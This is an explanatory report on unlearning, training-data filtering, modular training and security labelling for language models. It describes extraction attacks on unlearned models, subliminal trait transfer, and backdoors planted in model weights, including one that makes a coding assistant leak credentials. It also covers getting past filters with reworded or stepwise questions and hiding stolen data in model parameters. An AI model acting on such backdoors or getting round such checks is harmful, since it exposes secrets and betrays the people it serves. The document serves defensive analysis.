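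Next, a second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised its attempts when they failed. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a success. The success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

RMU also had the worst score on the standard measure, so its 84.3% doesn't show that successful forgetting is fragile. The result for a method called SimNPO is more worrying, because 74.7% of the attempts succeeded even though its Forget Quality was almost perfect, at 0.999.

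It is less certain that these answers are real memories. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reply that correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a fictitious author. A model not trained on him could infer this from his surname. The 74.7% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same attempts succeed against a model that was never trained on the two authors.

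The researchers also asked one person to check ten of the replies without seeing the judge's scores. The person agreed with the judge on seven. Of the other three, the judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks and narrowly missed one real leak. Even if the ten replies had been a random sample, the judge's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. But the judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap between the replies and the correct answers, which suggests the scores are far from arbitrary.

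The researchers translated the 40 plain questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks, although the measure was different. A tester who tried only translations might have concluded that the forgetting was robust.

The study also included two methods that add text or learned numbers to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Their Forget Quality was 0.27 and 0.41 when the model had to forget two authors, but below 0.01 when it had to forget 20. Anyone who has the weights file can undo either method by leaving out the addition.

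### Telling hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge

Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many of these tests can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. One of their main objections is that some tests give the model new information. If a tester retrains a model on the forgotten text and the model then recites it, it may have learned the text from the retraining. A prompt can also give away the answer, for instance by including enough detail to make it easy to guess.

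This could change the results considerably. If only half of the answers recovered from RMU in the Microsoft study were genuine memories, for example, its recovery rate would be about 42% instead of 84.3%, which is still a poor result for a method meant to remove the information.

The objection is strongest against tests that retrain a model on the forgotten text itself, and it also raises doubts about prompts written by another language model. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger, who kept the test answers out of the retraining data and checked that retraining alone taught a model almost nothing about the birthdays. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, and Shone and Dunlap did not have to train the 14 models before the right answers ranked first.

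A tester can separate hidden from relearned knowledge by applying the same recovery procedure to three models: the unlearned model, the original, and a control that never trained on the information. If a, b and c are their accuracies afterwards, then

hidden share = (a − c) / (b − c)

Anything the procedure teaches or makes easy to guess should also raise the control's score, so subtracting c removes it. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with the frozen layers, the original model scored 98% before unlearning, the unlearned model reached 92%, and the control, a model that had never seen the birthdays, got 31.2%. The hidden share is therefore roughly 91%. If the control had reached 90%, the hidden share would have been only 25%, and most of the apparent recovery would have been relearning.

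Recovering a piece of information after unlearning is stronger evidence that it remained in the weights if the model could not have guessed it. A model may be able to guess an author's birthplace or the answer to an exam question, but not a random eight-digit identifier. A company could plant such identifiers in its training data as canaries, unlearn them along with the real records, and then try to recover them. If the model produced one in full and neither the prompts nor any retraining contained it, the identifier would almost certainly have come from the weights.

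A stricter version follows from Deeb and Roger's definition. The company could train two models on transcripts that are identical except for the digits of one invented phone number, then apply the same unlearning method to both. If a tester who doesn't know which model is which can repeatedly match them to the right numbers, the method has left information behind. The tester doesn't need to extract the number, so this test could also detect partial traces.

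Obtaining the control model is usually the hardest part. For hazardous knowledge, somebody would have to train a large model without the relevant text, which is the expense that unlearning is supposed to avoid. The phone company could make its own control cheaply by repeating the fine-tuning without Ms Lindqvist's transcript. But that would itself be exact unlearning of the transcript, so the company would have little reason to keep the old model.

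## Keeping information out or separate during training

Because unlearning often leaves information in the weights, researchers have looked for ways to control what gets in. The phone company could leave Ms Lindqvist's transcript out of the training data, or make the model store what it learns from it in neurons that the company can delete later. Both approaches require someone to identify the sensitive documents before training. Differential privacy avoids this step by putting the same limit on how much each person's data can influence the model.

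### Filtering the training data

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text that had passed through a filter. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms that are typical of papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of documents passed at this stage.
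2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be dangerous. The program removes those above a threshold. This stage saves harmless documents, such as advice to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens.

Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

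On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when the prompt didn't list the possible answers. They also substantially resisted learning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after the original training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it gave the filtered models no new knowledge of dangerous biology.

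Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and language. Those tests measure abilities unrelated to biology, where a biology filter should do the least harm. The models were also fairly weak, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the benchmark's four-option questions correctly.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much computation, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material than getting the computation. Filtering better protects a random phone number such as Ms Lindqvist's, because nobody can teach it to the model without already having it.

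Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a document in its prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about dangerous biology when each prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data didn't consistently make a model harder to turn toxic. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude without learning any particular fact.

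### When a filter has nothing to recognise

Filters make mistakes in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the dangerous-biology classifier caught 98% of its targets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A higher threshold would spare more harmless documents but let more dangerous ones through. The phone company's filter would probably miss Ms Lindqvist's number if she had spelled it out in words, and a missed payment has no standard format for a filter to match.

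Sometimes no document contains anything for a filter to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
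2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one test, 8.9% of the original model's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher, 50.4% did.

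The teacher's instructions affect a few of the digits it generates. A student can learn to predict those digits directly, or it can acquire the preference that makes them more likely in this model. Nobody knows exactly why training sometimes produces the preference.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same base model. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student also had to learn through a LoRA adapter of a suitable size. A preference for cats passed most strongly through a small adapter, and a preference for eagles through one eight times larger. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights, and they found no sign of it in Llama 3.1.

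The student's system prompt, the standing instruction a developer puts before every conversation, also mattered. When the researchers trained the student with Qwen's usual system prompt but tested it with one that called it ChatGPT, wolves never appeared in more than 20% of its answers.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This fits their open models well, but Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A company could also create the conditions for subliminal learning by accident if it trained an adapter on the output of another copy of the same model and used the same system prompt throughout.

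These experiments transferred preferences for things such as animals, trees and bands. They show that inspecting each document for sensitive content isn't always enough to predict what a model will learn from it, though they don't show that lists of numbers can secretly carry a customer's record.

### Reserving neurons for one subject

A developer who can't catch every sensitive document can try to control where the model stores what it learns from them. Gradient routing does this by letting different kinds of text change different weights. Shilov and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, developed a version called selective gradient masking. To make biology removable, for example, it works like this:

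1. Before training, the developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for biology.
2. On text labelled as biology, the model uses the whole network to make its predictions, but the training program changes only the reserved weights.
3. On text labelled as something else, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. On text without a reliable label, the model trains normally, and all its weights can change.
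5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose the phone company adds a reserved weight, starting at 0, to its one-weight model. The model now multiplies the number of calls by the sum of the two weights. The company labels the first customer as sensitive. The prediction is 0.73, as before, but the whole correction of 0.27 goes to the reserved weight. For the second customer, the program switches the reserved weight off. The original weight, still 0.5, gives a prediction of 0.62, and the correction lowers it to 0.19. If the company now deletes the reserved weight, the model is exactly what training on the second customer alone would have produced.

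If the company had forgotten to label the first customer, the correction would have changed both weights. The general weight would have ended at 0.43, as in ordinary training, and deleting the reserved weight would not have changed that.

Larger networks cope much better with missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the Spanish from the model, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

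The likely reason is that labelled Spanish text makes the reserved neurons specialise in Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes those same neurons. The researchers call this absorption, and their measurements of how strongly different texts affected the weights mostly support this explanation.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much biology text each model needed before it matched the biology performance of a model trained on everything.

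| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million tokens |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Selective gradient masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because the models were too small to test for dangerous skills. They measured only how well the models predicted text.

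### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. The developer can delete the virology module from the public version of a model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions.

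When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions, and training always updates the module. When the model trains on general text, the program sometimes switches on a module at random, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present.

The researchers score a model on a subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same level. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as that model was halfway through training. In a test on children's stories, a small GRAM model scored 0.61 on a topic whose module the researchers had switched off. A model that had never trained on that topic scored 0.65 from its general English alone.

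A more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering would have, and had little effect on the model's general ability.

The results were similar at seven sizes from 50 million to five billion weights, although the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. At larger sizes, the model without the module fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models without the module were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

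GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. The average score on deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter treated all unlabelled text as harmless. However, the labels were removed at random. In practice, a classifier is likely to miss unusual documents, which may also be the least likely to activate the right module.

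The test of whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject was also fairly weak. It used about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it says that the general weights stay frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the main experiments, the program also updated the general weights on 30% to 50% of the batches of sensitive text. These updates help the model learn the subject but make the separation less complete. That may be acceptable for virology, where removing most of the knowledge is useful. It would be a poor choice for personnel files, because a salary could end up in the general weights and stay there after the developer deleted the module.

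Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers don't know how much of the separation would remain after the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so much with ordinary knowledge that no method can separate the two.

A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model can't use GRAM. But Roland and colleagues found that LoRA adapters worked about as well as GRAM in their main test, as long as the base model had never trained on the sensitive subjects. Bob's employer could therefore train one adapter on its personnel files and load it only for human-resources staff. The adapter would still need the same protection as the files. An employee with access to several departments' data might also get worse answers, because in the experiments, using several adapters at once made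 the model worse at every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

### Training a fresh model on a suppressed one's outputs

A developer who has already trained a model on unwanted material has another option. Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, and developers often use it to make cheaper versions of large models. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability p and the student gives it a probability s. Training reduces the difference between them,

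D = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/s)

which is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used distillation to show how little a model's outputs reveal about its weights. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. But when the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the one copied from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the English-only model.

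A developer who needs unlearning has no clean model to imitate, so the researchers applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher. A student with random initial weights relearned Korean much more slowly than this teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher still had hidden knowledge of Korean in its weights, but the student didn't start from those weights, and the knowledge barely showed in the outputs it learned from.

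Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.43 shrinks to about 0.17 before UNDO adds noise. A larger α makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn, but repairing the model then usually takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining would take. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

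UNDO did less well on a more realistic task, removing dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a Gemma model with two billion weights. The model became harder to retrain on those subjects, but its score on a standard test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small amount of text they used for the repair, 0.015% of the model's original training data. This explanation is plausible, but the strongest results still come from small models and simple tasks.

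A student might pick up hidden traits from its teacher's outputs through subliminal learning. A student with random weights should be fairly safe, since Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. An UNDO student keeps part of the teacher's weights, so there is less reason to think it is safe. The phone company would also have to choose its distillation text carefully, because the student could learn Ms Lindqvist's number if any of that text prompted the teacher to predict it.

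### Models with a lookup table

Some recent open-weight models keep part of what they learn in an explicit memory, a large table separate from the ordinary layers. In a design called Engram, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model uses the contents of those rows in its calculation.

This makes one kind of search easier, because the phone company could calculate which rows the name "Maria Lindqvist" leads to without experimenting on the model's neurons. But the rows contain learned numbers rather than readable text, and several phrases can lead to the same row. The table also doesn't list the phrases that use it, so the company would still need to know whose name to look up.

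The ordinary layers determine how the model uses what the table returns, and they can also store information. A detail that depends on a whole conversation, such as which customer disputed which bill, can't come from a lookup based on only a few tokens. So if the company cleared the rows for Ms Lindqvist's name, it would still have to test whether the model could produce her number.

A memory that is easy to address is also easier to tamper with. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes BadEngram, an attack in which researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by making small changes to a model's memory. In one experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and in another they confined the backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent open-weight model.

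An attacker who has chosen a trigger phrase can calculate which rows it leads to and change only those. Most other text would lead to different rows, so ordinary tests might not reveal the change. Anyone with the developer's original file could find the altered rows by comparing the two tables.

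## Applying information-security categories to a trained model

An organisation that can't list what information its model has retained still has to decide who may use the model and what to do if someone steals it. Information security has categories for such decisions, including sensitivity labels, access rights and rules for wiping disks, but they depend on the owner knowing what a file contains.

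Suppose a naval shipbuilder fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 of its own documents. Of these, 90,000 are public documents such as brochures and safety notices, and 9,900 are confidential, mostly contracts that show suppliers' prices. The other 100 are secret reports on how much noise a new submarine makes. All 2,000 employees may read the public documents, 400 may also read the confidential ones, and 25 may read everything.

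FIPS 199, the US government's standard for categorising information, is based on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Confidentiality and integrity are harder to protect for a model than for other files, but availability is not, because the company can keep a backup.

### When an answer discloses a secret

A file server can log who opened a secret report, but it is harder to tell whether a model's answer discloses what the report says. Suppose a report gives the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine. An employee without clearance asks a model for that distance, and it replies "about 8 kilometres". If the report gives the same figure, the model may have memorized it, worked it out from public facts or guessed. If the report gives a different figure, the model made its answer up. The employee can't tell which of these happened. Someone with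 clearance could check the answer against the report, but telling the employee that it was wrong would also reveal something about the real figure.

In *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, listed six kinds of attack that expose training data. They called their own suggestions for defence "a distressingly shallow set of ideas". NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2) includes attacks based on memorization, as KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Disclosure*. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks disclosure of sensitive information second in its 2025 list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Neither the taxonomy nor the list specifies what label the shipbuilder's model should carry.

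### Labelling by the most sensitive input

FIPS 199 gives a computer system the highest level of any information it holds. On the same principle, the shipbuilder's model is secret, and only 25 of the company's 2,000 employees may use it. The 375 employees who may read confidential documents but not secret ones cannot use it, even though they may read 99.9% of its training documents.

The rule is simple and doesn't depend on any test. It overprotects the model if the 100 secret reports left almost no trace in the weights. It can also underprotect the model, because documents can reveal more together than any one of them alone.

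It also depends on the documents having the right labels. If one in every 10,000 documents that employees marked as public were actually sensitive, the 90,000 "public" documents would include nine sensitive ones. Even organisations with long experience of secrecy have trouble classifying documents. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction".

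The burden of the rule grows over time, because every compressed copy and every further fine-tuned version also gets the secret label. The label stays the same even if the navy declassifies 99 of the 100 reports.

### Labelling by what tests get out

The company could instead label the model by what testers manage to extract. Suppose the testers divide the secret reports into 5,000 passages, try to extract 300 chosen at random, and get none. The company then labels the model confidential, and 400 people can use it.

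Even with this result, the model could contain about 50 secret passages that the same attack could extract, according to the calculation used for the hospital's patients. Better attacks or further fine-tuning could extract more, as fine-tuning did with copyrighted books.

The testing also takes a lot of effort, because the testers need clearance to read the secret reports, their prompts and results are themselves secret, and they have to repeat the work for each new version of the model.

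### Labelling by records of what went in

The company could also keep a record of every training document, with its label, its owner, the number of times training used it, and every model derived from the trained model. OWASP's *Development-time threats* calls such a record an AI bill of materials. If the navy later reclassifies a report, the company can find every model trained on it. An official deciding whether an engineer may use the model can see which projects the secret reports came from.

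These records show what the model trained on, but not what it retained, so they can't justify a label lower than that of the most sensitive input. They usually don't cover the base model, whose developer may not disclose its training data. The company has to start keeping the records before training and protect them, since a list of secret projects is itself sensitive.

| Basis for the label | Label in the example | Who may use the model | Main error | Main cost |
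|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive input | Secret | 25 people | Ignores how much the model retained | Few people can use the model |
| Test results | Confidential | 400 people | Treats failed extraction as absence | Cleared testers for every version |
| Training records | Secret, with a list of sources | Officials decide case by case | Can't show what the model retained | Complete records for every model |

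The shipbuilder would do best to combine the records with extraction tests. It can use the records to identify the most sensitive input, which sets the starting label, and raise the label if a successful extraction shows that a document was wrongly marked. A failed extraction shouldn't lower the label. If the company wants a model that more people can use, it can repeat the fine-tuning without the 100 secret reports. This takes one more training run and leaves out only 0.1% of the documents.

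### Why document permissions don't carry over

A file server controls access by checking who is asking and which document they want. When an employee asks the fine-tuned model a question, the company still knows who is asking, but the model answers without opening a document. To apply the old permissions, the company would have to switch off what the model learned from the secret reports whenever an uncleared employee asked a question, and it has no reliable way to find that knowledge in the weights.

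It could instruct the model not to discuss submarine noise with uncleared employees, but unusual wording can often get past such an instruction.

The alternative is to leave the documents in a searchable store, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The store keeps each document together with a list of the people who may read it.
2. An employee signs in and asks a question.
3. The program searches only the documents that this employee may read.
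4. The program adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer.

The weights stay the same, so one model can serve all 2,000 employees. If a manager loses access to the contracts at noon, a question they ask at one o'clock will return no contract text. Deleting a document also removes it, as in any database, except for copies in logs and backups.

The program has to check permissions before the model receives the text. If it retrieves secret passages for everyone and tells the model not to reveal them, the company is again relying on the model to follow an instruction. The store also needs as much protection as training data would, as OWASP points out. The system enforces whatever permissions are in place, so if someone has saved a secret report in a folder open to all staff, the search will make the report easier to find.

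Retrieval is also a limited substitute for training because it gives the model only a few passages at a time. The model may miss a pattern that runs through thousands of contracts, and it learns a specialised vocabulary less well from a few examples than from training. The shipbuilder could fine-tune the model on the public documents to teach it the vocabulary and leave the other documents in the store.

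US defence and intelligence agencies face the same choice. According to Fortune (2026), a small group of companies helps them use AI without exposing secrets, and the founder of one such company estimates the market at about $2 billion. The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that some suppliers use retrieval so that analysts see only what their jobs allow. The suppliers have an interest in recommending retrieval, but the technical argument for it does not depend on their claims. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says that giving the tools too much data creates a security risk, while giving them too little makes them less useful.

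### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models in classified settings could read such data to answer questions but were not trained on it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that this training could make answers more accurate when a situation resembles past events the public doesn't know about.

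The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* lists the controls a defence official described. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

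Using a copy is sensible because it keeps the secrets out of the company's commercial model, provided that neither the trained weights nor their outputs go back into it. But these controls mainly protect the data during training. MIT Technology Review's article, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warns of "unique security risks" because surveillance reports and similar intelligence would become part of the model.

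Two analysts with the same clearance may work on different regions and have no right to read each other's reports. If one model were trained on both sets of reports, either analyst might get the other's material from it. The reported controls don't address this problem. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of readers.

The Pentagon has since moved quickly to deploy AI on its classified networks, which is different from training AI on classified data. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" models. These may have been tuned on unclassified text such as manuals, so their deployment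 doesn't establish that the March plan has gone ahead.

### Breach notification

Many laws require an organisation to report a data breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it generally has to tell the authorities within days and, if it can, say roughly how many people the breach affects. If the risk to those people is high, it has to tell them too.

Suppose the shipbuilder's contracts contain personal details of 6,000 people, such as the bank details of self-employed suppliers. If a thief copies the contracts folder, the company can list everyone affected. If the thief copies the model instead, the company can only estimate who is at risk. Tests might extract the details of 40 people. Warning only those 40 would leave out anyone whose details a better attack could extract, but warning all 6,000 may alarm thousands whose details the model never memorized.

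Warning everyone seems better, because the thief can keep trying new attacks for years. The tests would also take time, so the company should run them before any theft and keep the results.

The GDPR makes an exception for data that the organisation has made unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. Anyone with a model's weights and a suitable computer can run the model and question it, so unencrypted weights don't count as unintelligible, even though they are a file of numbers. A company whose weights are stolen should claim the exception only if it had encrypted the file and the thief didn't get the key.

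Disclosure through the model's answers is harder to notice than theft. An employee who receives a supplier's bank details in an ordinary reply triggers no alarm. To detect this, the company would have to keep the questions and answers and search them for personal details, which would create another sensitive collection of data.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable business information only while it is secret and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The suppliers' prices in the shipbuilder's contracts might qualify as trade secrets. A supplier that agreed to let the shipbuilder's buyers see its prices may not have agreed to let every user of an AI model ask about them.

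Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, considers in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (2026) what the experiments of Liu and colleagues with copyrighted books mean for companies with confidential data. A company may have shared such data with an AI vendor because the vendor said that its models don't store data. That assurance now looks like weak support if the company has to show in court that it took reasonable measures to keep the data secret. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own data might also cause the model to reveal another firm's secrets, just as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels caused models to reproduce other authors' text.

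Tishler sees no reason why the same mechanism wouldn't apply to confidential business information. One reason it might not is that models retain repeated text much better. Many of the books were popular, and much of their text appears repeatedly on the web, whereas a confidential price list may occur only once in the training data. The risk is plausible, but the book experiments don't measure it.

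An owner who suspects misuse also has to prove it. Tishler asks how a plaintiff could show that a particular stolen file contributed to a model's abilities. It is good evidence if the model recites a long, distinctive passage from the file, but the case is much harder to make if the model has only become better at estimating prices. A supplier could prepare by giving each customer a price list with a different invented part number. If one of those numbers later appeared in a model's output, the supplier would know which copy it came from.

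### Sanitisation

NIST's guide SP 800-88 defines sanitisation as making access to data on a disk or other medium infeasible for a given level of effort. Depending on the effort it expects from an attacker, an organisation can overwrite the data, use methods that defeat laboratory recovery, or destroy the medium. These methods work on a disk that holds a model. The shipbuilder can also keep the model encrypted and destroy the key. But it has no reliable way to sanitise only what the model learned from the 100 secret reports.

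Unlearning may protect information only against "a given level of effort." An unlearned model may withhold the secret reports from an employee who can only type questions, but not from someone who has the weights and can retrain it. After suitable tests, the company might let more people query the model, but it should keep the weights file labeled secret.

Sanitising part of a file is easier when someone has hidden data in digits that the model barely uses. Kegelmeyer and colleagues show how this works in a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by comparing measurements with thresholds:

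1. The attacker's training code compresses and encrypts the training data, then converts it to a long string of digits.
2. The code keeps the first two decimal places of each threshold and replaces the next four with digits from the string. In one example, 0.323750 becomes 0.329833.
3. The attacker obtains the finished model, reads off the replaced digits and decrypts them.

The changes to the tree's thresholds are so small that it should sort nearly all cases as before. Rounding every threshold to two decimal places would erase the hidden data without much harm to the model. The slides also describe a method in which the code generates random-looking images and gives each one a label that stands for one bit of the stolen data. The model learns those labels along with its normal task, and the attacker later recovers the bits by showing it the same images. Rounding is unlikely to remove this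 data because it is part of the model's learned behaviour.

The company also has to find every copy, including backups, compressed versions and snapshots from training, which is impossible once it has published the weights.

### Harmless items that reveal something together

Security officers have long known that individually harmless documents can be sensitive as a collection. NIST's guide to categorising information, SP 800-60, warns about this, and US rules on classified information call it classification by compilation. Suppose one of the shipbuilder's public notices asks fishing boats to avoid a bay in May, a public tender seeks underwater microphones for delivery in April, and a press release mentions that acoustics engineers will spend the spring on the coast. Together, they suggest where and when the navy will measure the submarine's noise.

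An officer who notices that public documents reveal something sensitive when combined can give the collection a higher label than any of its documents. But 90,000 documents make about four billion pairs and more than 100 trillion groups of three, so nobody can check them all. An outsider could always have read the same documents, but searching them took time. A model that was trained on all of them, or that retrieves them from a store, may supply the connection in answer to one question. Retrieval systems check permissions one document at a time, so they don't prevent this kind of disclosure.

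A user can also combine answers that reveal little individually. Suppose the trial will take place in one of 64 coastal zones, and a filter blocks any answer that names the zone. The user asks whether the trial is in the northern half, then whether it is in the eastern half of that area, and so on. Each truthful answer halves the number of possible zones, so six answers identify the right one:

64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

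Each answer reveals at most one bit. The company could detect the pattern only by considering all six answers together, but six colleagues could each ask one of the questions.

KC and colleagues describe a related harm to individuals, which they call compositional harm. Each step must be lawful by itself, the harm must depend on every step, and the whole chain must break the rules of the setting in which the person first shared the information.

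In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the illness. The person talks to a chatbot about fear of the cancer returning, with the chatbot's memory feature switched on. Later, the chatbot helps fill in an insurance form. It doesn't mention cancer, but it uses the earlier conversation to add regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the person as a higher risk. The chatbot company and the insurer never exchange data, and a separate review of each might find nothing wrong.

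The example shows why a search for copied records can miss harm. But it concerns a memory feature, which stores notes that a user can inspect and delete. The second condition would be harder to establish for a trained model, because the model may have learned the same fact from several documents, so no single one was necessary. Critics could also dispute the first condition. KC and colleagues acknowledge the objection that reusing health information for an insurance form may already break data protection rules.

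### Planted behaviours and where a model came from

Integrity means that nobody has altered information without permission. A model trained only on public documents may need no secrecy but still need strong protection against tampering, for example if engineers rely on it for safety instructions.

OWASP distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model misbehave on ordinary inputs, from backdoors, which affect only particular inputs. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of revealing sabotage. In OWASP's example of a backdoor, an attacker manipulates a missile's camera system so that it mistakes a house for a fighter plane only if the house has a white cross on its door. A test on pictures of ordinary houses would not reveal the backdoor.

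Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by trying inputs at random. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. Testers could speed this up by putting many candidates in one prompt, but an attacker could choose a longer trigger.

Planting a backdoor can be cheap. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put one in an open-weight Alibaba model. When the model worked as a coding assistant and encountered the trigger, it disclosed a project's credentials.

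Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on such risks in October. It advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a model came from before testing what it does. The reason it gives is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The main tool for this is a cryptographic signature:

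1. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the weights file. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.
2. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The shipbuilder calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key.

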